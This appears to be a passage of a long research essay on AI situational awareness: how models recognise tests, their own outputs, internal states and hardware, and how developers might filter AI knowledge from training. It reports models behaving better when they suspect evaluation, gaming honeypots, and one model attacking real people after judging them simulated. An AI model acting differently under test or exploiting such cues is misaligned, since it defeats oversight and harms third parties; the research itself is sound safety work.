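Pretraining also gives a general model the idea that it could be undergoing a test. The sentence-pair translator has probably never learned what a test of an AI system is, so it can't infer from the clues that it is in one. A general model has been trained on exam papers, benchmark descriptions and transcripts of safety tests. The 2026 survey post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research and METR, two organizations that test AI models, in its written reasoning. It called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning staged opportunities to misbehave. It had presumably learned the names and the phrase in training.

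A model's prior probability that it is being tested may be too high. Researchers publish transcripts of tests, while most real conversations stay private, so a model that relied on published text would overestimate how common tests are. Reinforcement learning could add to this bias, because almost every task at that stage is a graded exercise.

This second mechanism is a conjecture, but it fits what Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI observed. Their 2026 paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found an increase in reasoning that draws on a model's awareness of its situation while OpenAI was training o3 and later models for capability. According to an Apollo talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the organization once removed every example showing test awareness from an early stage of a short training run, but the awareness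 still rose over the rest of the run. Cleaning the fine-tuning examples evidently does not rid a model of an idea it already has.

### How much could a capable learner reconstruct?

A much stronger claim is that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out its whole setup from very little data, without having read about it first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the best-known case for this in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*. In the story, a human civilization far cleverer than ours notices stars changing brightness in a pattern that encodes images. People study a few of these images and, after a great deal of thought, infer that their universe is a simulation and work out the physics of the world outside it. Yudkowsky also wrote that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

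An AI service would be in the same position as those people, except that it would see contracts instead of stars. The argument rests on the correct observation that people extract only a small part of the information in what they see. A single webcam frame can hold millions of bits, while identifying which of eight chips a service runs on takes only three.

One way to make the claim exact is to give every hypothesis a prior that depends on its length. In Solomonoff induction, an idealized theory of learning from data, a hypothesis that takes L bits to write as a program starts with a weight of roughly 2^−L. No computable hypothesis starts at zero, but if one takes 1,000 bits more to describe than its rival, the data must favor it by a factor of 2^1000 before the two are equally probable. A learner starting from nothing would face a penalty like this for the idea of a translation company that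 tests its software, since it would first need some idea of companies, languages and software. For a model that has read about all of these, the same hypothesis is short, and even a prior of one in a million corresponds to only about 20 bits.

Pretraining removes most of the difficulty that makes Yudkowsky's scenario extraordinary. To infer that it is a language model working for a law firm, a general model only has to select that hypothesis from situations it already knows, rather than invent it.

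Selecting the correct hypothesis still requires data that differ between one situation and another. If a German lease would read the same whichever chip processed it, its likelihood ratio is 1 for every pair of chips, so it gives the model no evidence about which chip it runs on. Yudkowsky's example concerns gravity, a law that affects nearly everything a webcam might record, whereas the choice of a chip supplier is incidental and may leave no trace in the text. Evidence about deployment falls in between, since contracts often reveal the client's industry and country but rarely who operates the translator.

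Even when inputs contain traces of a model's situation, rival explanations limit what it can infer. Newton's theory also predicts that the apple will fall, and Yudkowsky allowed that it might still be the favored hypothesis after three frames. Likewise, a clean, isolated German sentence could come from a test, a language student, or a program that splits documents before sending them for translation. More thinking can produce more such explanations without ruling any out.

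Computation also limits how much a model can infer. Solomonoff induction requires considering every program, which no real computer can do, and Yudkowsky's civilization had ages to think between messages. A model that translates German directly into English does a fixed amount of calculation per word. Developers relax this limit when they let a model write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, as they might when it translates a difficult contract.

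In his footnote on collusion, Drexler responded to such powerful inference only by arguing that systems capable of it would also recognize the risks of colluding. That defends his plan to have AI systems check one another, but it gives up the claim that they would stay ignorant. To defend that claim, he had to rely on the absent-information premise, which does not rule out inferences that the data support. A general model's data include a large body of writing on how people build and test AI.

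### Recognizing a test

Test recognition is the best-measured case of this kind of inference, because researchers know which inputs are tests and can score the models' answers. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from benchmarks and others from real use. They asked models how likely each one was to be an evaluation.

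They scored the answers by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, and a simple human baseline reached 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents, which use tools over many steps, than on ordinary chats. The people's success suggests many of the tests were unrealistic.

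*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the clues found in that earlier study, including testing jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. It also raises a problem with the study's method, because asking a model whether it is being tested gives it a clue that it is.

Their own experiment avoided the question by reading the network's activations. They took an assistant version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and averaged its activations separately over contexts that suggested testing and contexts that suggested real use. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction and scored new prompts by how far each prompt's activations pointed along it. This probe had an AUC of 0.816 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset. A random direction scored 0.517 and a classifier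 using only prompt length scored 0.584, so the probe was responding to more than length.

The team then applied the probe to tests of deception. The probe classified all the prompts in an insider-trading scenario as test-like, along with 94 percent of those in a set about deliberate underperformance and 81 percent of those in a set about roleplaying. The figure was 37 percent for a fourth set, whose short entries described fairly realistic situations. The probe also misclassified some real users' math questions as tests, because they resembled benchmark problems.

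Researchers usually measure these scores on collections in which tests are common. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of tests and 20 percent of real interactions, for a likelihood ratio of 4. In a collection that is half tests, 80 percent of the flagged items are tests. In a service where one input in a hundred is a test, only about 4 percent of the flagged items would be tests, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

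These 2025 results understate what current models can do. According to the Apollo talk, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model that researchers noticed mentioning tests, which it did in one or two percent of cases. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a rate of 10 to 15 percent in audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, the Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost nothing to near the level of American models. One of the American models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored nearly 80 percent. The laboratory attributed the rise to generally improved capability, which is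 what one would expect if recognizing a test is ordinary inference.

The highest figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A Chinese news report on that post, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), specifies that these cases are episodes of one pre-deployment test. The figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, so it presumably includes episodes in which the model then dismissed it.

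The figure also doesn't establish how well Mythos 5.2 recognizes tests, because there is no matching figure for real use. If the model raised the same possibility in 90 percent of genuine tasks, its suspicion would have a likelihood ratio of only 96/90, or about 1.07, and would barely help distinguish tests from real tasks. If it did so in 1 percent of them, the ratio would be 96.

Wrong suspicions can be serious. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated parts of the test. It correctly believed it was in an evaluation but misjudged how far the evaluation extended. Models from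 other companies gave similar results.

### Does recognition change behavior?

A model could identify every test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a more direct measure than the 96 percent figure of whether recognizing a test affects behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from an automated behavioral audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked the awareness to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

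The 43 percent excludes cases where Mythos 5.2 recognized a test but the recognition had no visible link to a choice, because those would score below 6. The figure also depends on a judge's interpretation of the readouts. Nobody removed the awareness to see whether the choice would change.

In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the change. Awareness might have made the model more careful in those transcripts, or less careful if it concluded that nothing real was at stake. The objection seems right, because Anthropic's published guidance is for Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and the 43 percent figure is hard to compare with that standard without knowing what the model would otherwise have done.

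An experiment can make the comparison by changing only what the model is told. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse. In a honeypot task, the model took an illegitimate shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

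The comparison covers one environment and one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most telling of the changes described in an earlier post. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, but other observations in the same post suggest that the honeypot results make Fable 5.2 look better behaved than it is. The model almost never cheated in most of peralice's staged environments, but it exploited a weakness in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. It may have learned to avoid shortcuts mainly when they looked like traps.

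OpenAI reported a different result in November 2026. Stating the test's objective made a significant difference, but stating that a test was under way did not. The two findings are compatible because the sentence added to Fable's prompt also gives an objective, which is to measure how agents behave. A model told only that it is in a test may not have enough information to work out what would count as doing well. If it is also told that the test concerns its conduct, it can infer which behavior the graders want.

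Unstated clues also seem to matter. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* reports that, in about 32,000 runs on six models, test-like wording in a prompt predicted changes in how often the models refused requests. No single added clause had a reliable effect after statistical correction, but the combined pattern was compatible with small effects adding up, as weak clues do in Bayesian updating. Prompt wording also predicted these changes better than mentions of a test in a model's written reasoning did. These results are correlational, and wording that suggests a test could affect refusals for other reasons.

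Test results can become less reliable when a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by the research company Goodfire and UK AISI, found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this makes them look safer, according to a summary by Bharadwaj. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark, which raised doubts about the integrity of its capability scores.

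Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested real deployment restored 83 percent of the lost accuracy, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction restored less than 5 percent. The direction that best distinguished tests from real use therefore had little effect on this behavior, even though the behavior clearly depended on that distinction. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, weakening the internal features associated with test awareness increased misaligned behavior, but similar steering had little effect on another model.

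A model's stated belief about its situation may not drive its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its claims that a situation was simulated may have been partly an excuse. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

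The experiments suggest that the effect is sometimes large and varies greatly between models and tasks. Anthropic describes it as modest in Claude Sonnet 5, which may be accurate, but the effect may be quite different in Fable 5.2.

### A service with short, uniform inputs

None of these experiments used a translation service, and a translator has much less to go on than the models they tested. An agent in a simulated office sees files, tools, colleagues' names and the results of its own actions, any of which may look wrong. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a test. The contract translator sees only a clause and perhaps a glossary. The low figure for the short, realistic scenarios in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggests that having less to go on makes a difference.

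The translator's developers can also make a test identical to real work. With the clients' permission, they could take one in every hundred finished contracts, run them through the translator again and have a lawyer grade the English. Every feature of the text would then be as common in tests as in real jobs, so every likelihood ratio would be 1. The input wouldn't change the probability of a test, however intelligent the translator was. The developers wouldn't have to remove any knowledge of AI from the model.

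OpenAI makes a similar point about general assistants on its alignment blog, arguing that evidence from real conversations is less vulnerable to models behaving differently because they are being tested. Testing on real inputs suits a translator better than an agent, because translating an old contract again is harmless, while finding out whether an agent would misuse a company's bank account requires a fake bank. But a sample of real contracts will not cover rare dangers. To test how the translator handles a clause containing hidden instructions, a developer will probably have to write one, and it may look artificial.

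A disadvantage of uniform inputs is that anything unusual stands out. A general assistant receives news articles all day, so a sentence from one is no evidence of a test. The same sentence is a strong clue for a translation model that was fine-tuned on contracts and receives almost nothing else. Public translation benchmarks would be particularly poor tests for this model, because the base model may also have read them in pretraining. A company that tested only on such benchmarks could end up with a service that knows little about its deployment but easily recognizes its tests.

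Length matters too, because small clues accumulate. Suppose each clause in a made-up test contract is slightly artificial, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of a test. If the clauses were independent, a hundred of them would give a combined ratio of 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and would raise the odds that the contract is a test from 1 to 99 to roughly 139 to 1. The true figure would be much lower, because one person probably wrote all the clauses and they would not be independent. Translating each clause separately, with no memory of the others, would prevent the accumulation. But the translator would then have trouble using the same English word for "Lieferant" on page 2 and page 40, and inconsistent terms are a serious fault in a contract.

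Even a translator that recognizes a test has fewer ways to respond than an agent does. Translation tests usually aim for accurate translation, as the job does, so the translator learns little about what else the graders might want by recognizing one. It could still translate more carefully in tests than in real work, which would lead the company to overestimate its quality. If the service is a general assistant with a short prompt, it might also refuse more or less often in tests. It could refuse to translate a threatening letter in an obvious test but translate the same letter for a lawyer who needs it as evidence, or the reverse.

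The company could check its own service instead of relying on results from agents. It could train a probe to distinguish test sentences from real clauses using the translator's activations, then compare the probe, as Nguyen and colleagues did, with a random direction and with simple measures such as length. If the probe beat those controls, the test sentences would differ from real clauses in ways the network represents, and the company could look for those differences and remove them. To find out whether the differences affect the English translation, it would have to put the same clause in both the test and real settings and compare the translations.

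## What a model can learn from its own outputs, internal states and hardware

An AI translator has some evidence about itself that doesn't come from customers: its own earlier words, the internal states that training has shaped, and the physical machine it runs on. The argument from the data processing inequality depends on facts about the substrate reaching the output only through training data and inputs. Those facts could also reach it through any of these three sources, even if a developer cleaned every document and prompt.

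### Reading its own words

A language model generates one token at a time and adds each to its input before generating the next. If the adapted translator handles a contract in one pass, by page 40 it has processed 39 pages of its own English. That text is evidence about the model, just as GPT-4o's German replies were evidence from which it could infer that it was the chatbot Pangolin.

Entropy measurements by G. and Lindsey showed that assistants are more confident when they continue their own text. To rule out that this was only because some models write more predictable text than others, the researchers had five assistants process answers from all five. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

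Part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise S of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token beforehand. The researchers added one token to a fixed context and measured how the entropy H of the next prediction changed:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

The entropy H is also the average surprise when a model samples from its own probabilities, so S − H measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. A token more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what follows. The slope a was similar in base and assistant models. The constant β was near zero except in chat format, where it was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Pushing the activations toward high surprise raised the entropy, which suggests that the model's internal measure of surprise helps cause the change in entropy.

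A model could react like this without representing that it wrote the text. If a human translator happened to make all the choices the model would have made, the model would presumably become just as confident.

The same researchers found a second ability that looks more like recognition. They asked Llama 3.1 to think of a food, sometimes supplied the first words of its answer ("Haggis is"), and then asked whether someone had done so. In five subject areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, Llama gave the correct verdict a probability of 56 to 99 percent. When the researchers replaced its stored activations for the question with activations from a question about haggis, the probability fell below 1 percent in four areas and to 16 percent in the fifth. Llama apparently compares the answer with what it was going to say. This comparison did not use the internal measure of surprise.

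Models are much less reliable at recognizing their own writing when they see only the finished text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written each of 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones. Each model had written a tenth of them. The models averaged 82 percent accuracy on the short texts and 72 percent on the longer ones, while answering "no" every time would have scored 90 percent. When they had to pick the author from a list of ten, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time. For the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their guesses were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of the texts. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the author because it wrongly believed that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

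*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports the opposite for Llama 3.1 70B. The model distinguished its own writing from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, even from a sentence or two. Llama was not among the ten models in the earlier study, and those models' errors may come more from false beliefs about who writes well than from a lack of information. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a classifier could use a model's activations to tell the model's news summaries from human ones, and that the signal was spread through most of the network. But a classifier trained on that contrast might be detecting machine writing in general rather than that model's writing.

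A service that receives text from other AI services might also recognize them. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models from five families to name the family of the model that wrote a single response. The models answered correctly 33.8 percent of the time when the writer was released early enough to appear in their training data, and 14.9 percent when it was newer.

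The paper also reports that models are best at identifying their own family, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Its measure, F1, combines precision (how many of a model's claims are right) and recall (how many true cases it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On mathematics, GPT models scored 0.37 for their own family. If the five families were equally common, a model that named its own family every time would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33.

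### Describing habits that nobody described

The adapted translator cannot infer the details of its own fine-tuning from general facts about AI, but it may be able to learn some of them more directly. The models described in *Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and others, 2025) learned about their training this way, and called themselves risky after being trained on risky choices.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a follow-up that addresses the objection that "risky" is an easy guess. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to make decisions using randomly generated weights for each attribute of the options. The models could report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from pretraining text.

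A simple mechanism may be enough to produce this ability, called behavioral self-awareness. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports producing it with a single rank-1 adapter, which has only 8,192 parameters for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Adding one fixed vector to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. Perhaps the same direction that makes a model choose the riskier lottery also makes the word "risky" more likely when it describes itself. If so, the model would not need to examine its choices to describe them. In these experiments, the self-awareness was also specific to each task, with separate representations for different tasks.

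Fine-tuning can therefore teach the translator something about its own training. If the company trains it to choose the wording that favors the client, it may become able to describe this policy even though no document mentions it, which would be useful to an auditor. So keeping descriptions of the training out of the data does not guarantee that the translator will stay ignorant of how it was trained.

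### Noticing a change inside the network

Lindsey tested whether models can report on their internal states as they occur. He made a vector for a concept such as "bread" by recording Claude's activations when a prompt asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

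Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best of the 2025 models he tested. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

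*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The table shows how often each model reported an injection.

| Model | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, counting only correctly named concepts | 0% |
| Gemma 3, base model | 40–42% | 42% |
| Gemma 3, assistant | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, assistant with refusals disabled | 64% | 7% |

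The base model makes these reports equally often in both conditions, so they can't be used to tell the conditions apart. Training another model, OLMo, to imitate example replies did not fix this, but training it on pairs of better and worse replies did. The last row suggests that assistants detect more than they report, presumably because they learned in training to deny having thoughts.

It is less clear what the models detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that changed only the prompt, by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 often reported these changes as injections too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance at telling the two apart. The models may have been responding to anything unusual, without representing where it came from. *Emergent Introspection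 in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, although some evidence of introspection survived its controls.

A working service, such as one that translates contracts, would get even less from this ability because it isn't told to watch for injected thoughts. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, only 2 of 50 injection trials suggested awareness.

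If models had good access to their internal states, one might expect them to predict their own behavior well. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested this by asking models to predict which words they would associate with a given word, whether they would answer a sensitive question, and which of several questions they would find harder. The researchers then gave the models the same tasks in separate sessions and compared the results with the predictions.

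Guessing would score 50 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, averaging 73 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50 and the far smaller Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58. Gemini correctly predicted whether it would answer a sensitive question only 32 percent of the time. Most models erred on this test mainly by predicting a refusal and then answering.

These scores understate self-knowledge a little, because a model that samples its words may list different associations each time, and no single prediction can match them all. The models are also more than a year old. Still, compared with the results for the risk-seeking models, the scores suggest that a model may be able to state a broad tendency that training gave it without being able to say how it will answer a particular question. Ezra and colleagues say language models are weak at this because they cannot run themselves to find out.

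### Traces of the machine

A German lease contains the same text whatever chip the AI translator runs on, so a translator without tools that says it runs on Nvidia chips is repeating what it learned from training text about similar models. The answer may well be right, but it doesn't meet Lindsey's definition of introspection, which requires that a report would change if the state it describes were different. The company running the translator could test this by moving it to another maker's chips and asking again.

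Hardware leaves traces in the network's arithmetic. Suppose a machine rounds to whole numbers after each addition. Adding 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5 from left to right gives 102, but adding the last two first gives 101. Chips differ in the order and precision of such operations. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to recognize the resulting patterns in a model's output probabilities. With full access to the model, the classifiers told graphics chips apart with 84 to 100 percent accuracy. With access only to its outputs, they were up to three times as accurate as guessing. They could not distinguish some very similar chips because the chips' calculations gave the same results.

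Those classifiers learned from examples labeled with the right chip. A language model never receives such labels for its own activations, so it could be unable to identify the chip even if the traces are present.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, tested this with a closely related property, numerical precision, which is how many bits the machine uses for each number. They ran Qwen3-1.7B in nine formats, from 32 bits down to 2, and asked it to name the current one. It was right 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. However, a probe could identify the coarsest formats almost perfectly from the model's activations. Three formats differed only in the arithmetic, and the probe could separate them only weakly in the first layers and not at all by the middle of the network. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which also studies whether models are aware of their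 own precision, reports that accuracy in classifying responses by precision also stayed around chance.

Dai and Fan then modified the model so that it could detect its numeric format. They added a token whose stored values round differently in each format, an attention component that carries the resulting code to later positions, and a set of neurons trained to turn the code into an answer. The modified model named its format correctly in 99.9 percent of trials. Training extra neurons without the special token had failed to separate the four finest formats. A service is therefore unlikely to develop this ability by accident, at least for telling those four formats apart.

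### The evolved radio

A much simpler system makes it easier to see the step from being affected by hardware to having information about it. In 2002, Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. A program connected ten transistors in different ways, measured each physical circuit's output, and bred new designs from the best. Because stable oscillation almost never arises by chance, the scoring rule also rewarded strong output, even if it was noise.

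Ten of 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's tracks acting as an aerial, and these signals were steady enough to score well during the program's two-millisecond measurement. Some of the working oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighboring bench, apparently because they were sensitive to tiny disturbances in the power supply. Setting up the circuit again restored the oscillation whether the iron was on or off, but only if the program set the switches in the original order.

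Both kinds of circuit depended on physical features of the laboratory that nobody had listed as inputs. The radio circuit carried information about the computers, since its output changed with their signals. But as far as the experiment shows, it had no representation of a computer that it could use for anything else, such as telling one computer from another or responding when one was switched off. The oscillators only reacted to a disturbance in the power supply, which is even further from representing a soldering iron. Every calculation in Qwen likewise depended on the number format, but only the added components gave the model a representation of the format that could affect its answers.

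The absent-information premise holds only if the developer's list of inputs is complete, and in this experiment it was not. Software hides most of these effects from a language model, and a service that relied on the quirks of one chip would fail when the company moved it to another. But learning systems still find routes their designers missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such surprises from across machine learning, including behavior that developers had thought impossible.

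### What tools add

An agent that can run code can look up details of the computer where its code runs, instead of inferring them from rounding errors. On most computers, one command lists the processor and memory, another lists any graphics chips, and others show the user's name, the running programs and the network address. The model receives the results as text and can combine them with what it already knows about such machines. In the terms of the inequality, X now includes text produced by K.

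The document may describe the wrong machine, though. Many agents run their code on a customer's laptop or a rented server while the network itself runs in a distant data center. Suppose there are eight equally likely chips, the command reports one of them, and the chance that the network shares that machine is 30 percent. If the two machines are otherwise unrelated, the probability that the network runs on the reported chip is

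0.3 + 0.7 × 1/8 ≈ 0.39.

That is far better than one in eight, but an agent that believed the reading would usually be wrong. A model that runs locally, like those in the home-automation system, could read its own hardware directly.

Tools also help with the other kinds of knowledge. A web search can find documents that developers published about the model after its training ended, which would have corrected GPT-5's belief that GPT-5 did not exist. An agent with access to its own programming interface can send itself a question and read the answer, which removes the obstacle that Ezra and colleagues identified. It can also time the reply, which gives some indication of the hardware.

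The table shows the most that each source seems likely to supply. A service without tools has only the first two.

| Item | Its own outputs | Its internal states | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Signs of machine writing, and sometimes of a model family | Little beyond what training taught it to say | The model's name and documentation |
| Hardware | Almost nothing | Traces that ordinary models cannot report | The chips and memory of whatever machine runs the code |
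| Training | Conspicuous habits | Broad tendencies from fine-tuning | Published reports, and training files if it can open them |
| Deployment | Signs that someone has altered its replies | Almost nothing | Users, file names, programs and network addresses |
| Testing | Altered replies, which may suggest a test | At most a signal that something is unusual | Test scripts, or a simulated computer with details missing |

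The last column depends on which tools the company provides. If the contract translator can only look up statutes and glossary entries, it will learn about law and terminology. If it can open a command line to convert file formats, it can also read the name of its working folder, which might be "client_contracts" or "translation_test_3". The company could instead provide a tool that takes a file and returns the converted version, so the translator could do the same job without seeing the folder name.

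## Training general models without knowledge of AI

A developer could also leave text about AI out of a general model's pretraining data, so that there would be no knowledge of AI to remove later. According to a 2023 proposal, a deceptive model that behaves well only while people are checking would need to know that it is an AI system in training, roughly how the training works, how release differs from testing, and what its overseers look for. It could hardly work all that out from text on other subjects. The simplest version of the proposal is to exclude machine learning papers and the main alignment forums from the training data.

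The proposal answers three objections. The first is that labs want AI systems to help with alignment research, and a model trained this way would know nothing about it. Labs could test the model first and then fine-tune it on the research. The second is that the removed text may be of high quality. But alignment writing is a tiny share of any large training set, and developers already discard text for other reasons. (Reflection AI, for example, filtered sexual content and unnecessary personal data out of the training text for Beam.) The third is that a very capable model might infer the missing facts. Nobody knows how much it could infer, but the proposal treats filtering as a low-effort precaution that is worth taking even if it only partly works.

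Developers can filter training data by date. If a model as capable as GPT-4 were trained only on text from before 2020, its training data would contain very little about systems like it. If the cutoff were 2000 and assistant training taught the model to call itself human, it would probably lack the facts it needed to work out its situation. More capable models might need earlier cutoffs, because they could extrapolate further into the future from their training data.

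### From blocklists to single tokens

Filtering by subject means sorting hundreds of millions of documents, so most of the work has to use very little computing. O'Brien and colleagues used two stages to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. First, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple text search checked every training document against this blocklist. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further review. A classifier, a small network fine-tuned to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, then examined the rest. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing that training took.

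Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier had 98 percent recall and 44 percent precision, so it caught nearly everything it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering some biology out of the data. A model can score 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team used a version that hid the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the team saw no loss on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

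The filtered models could still use facts they were given in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert with a certain paper's abstract at hand, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A translator trained without text on AI could therefore probably still handle a contract for AI services if the company supplied a short glossary, but it could also learn what it is from one careless paragraph in its prompt. Adding an unlearning method that scrambles activations stopped models from using the abstracts, but a translator with that safeguard might garble every clause about AI.

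Filtering whole documents is also crude because the filter must keep or discard each one in full. A newspaper profile of a Berlin company might contain two sentences on how the company trains its language model. If the filter keeps the profile, a model may learn from those sentences. GPT-2's developers trained it on English pages, and it learned basic French from the little French quoted in some of them.

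Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out only the tokens about an unwanted subject, in this case medicine, and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. A small classifier labeled each token as medical or not. In one version of the method, the model still read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

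The researchers expressed the effect in terms of computing. Let C be the computing used to train the filtered model, and let C₀ be the computing that an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

C / C₀.

In the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens slowed the learning of medical text by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering documents. The model trained with replaced tokens was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model given one seven-thousandth of the training. It scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than an ordinary model on biology, and about the same on other subjects. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The slowdown grew steadily with model size, which is encouraging, although even the largest models were tiny by current standards.

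Filtered models could still recognize the missing subject. A probe on their activations distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as a probe on an ordinary model did, though it was poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that the models were detecting unfamiliar material. This can be useful, since the token-filtered models were easier to train to refuse medical questions. The company could perhaps train a filtered translator to pass any clause about AI to a human. But a very capable model might also detect that AI was the only industry missing from its knowledge and try to infer the reason.

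### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also change the network instead of the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, lists data filtering and changes to a model's architecture and activations as ways to prevent an unwanted capability during training. Shilov and colleagues' method, a form of knowledge localization, trains the model on all the data but controls which parameters learn from it.

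In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 neurons for the unwanted subject. Documents labeled as unwanted could change only these reserved parts. Documents labeled as safe ran through the network with the reserved parts switched off, so that the rest learned to work without them. All other documents trained the whole network normally. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

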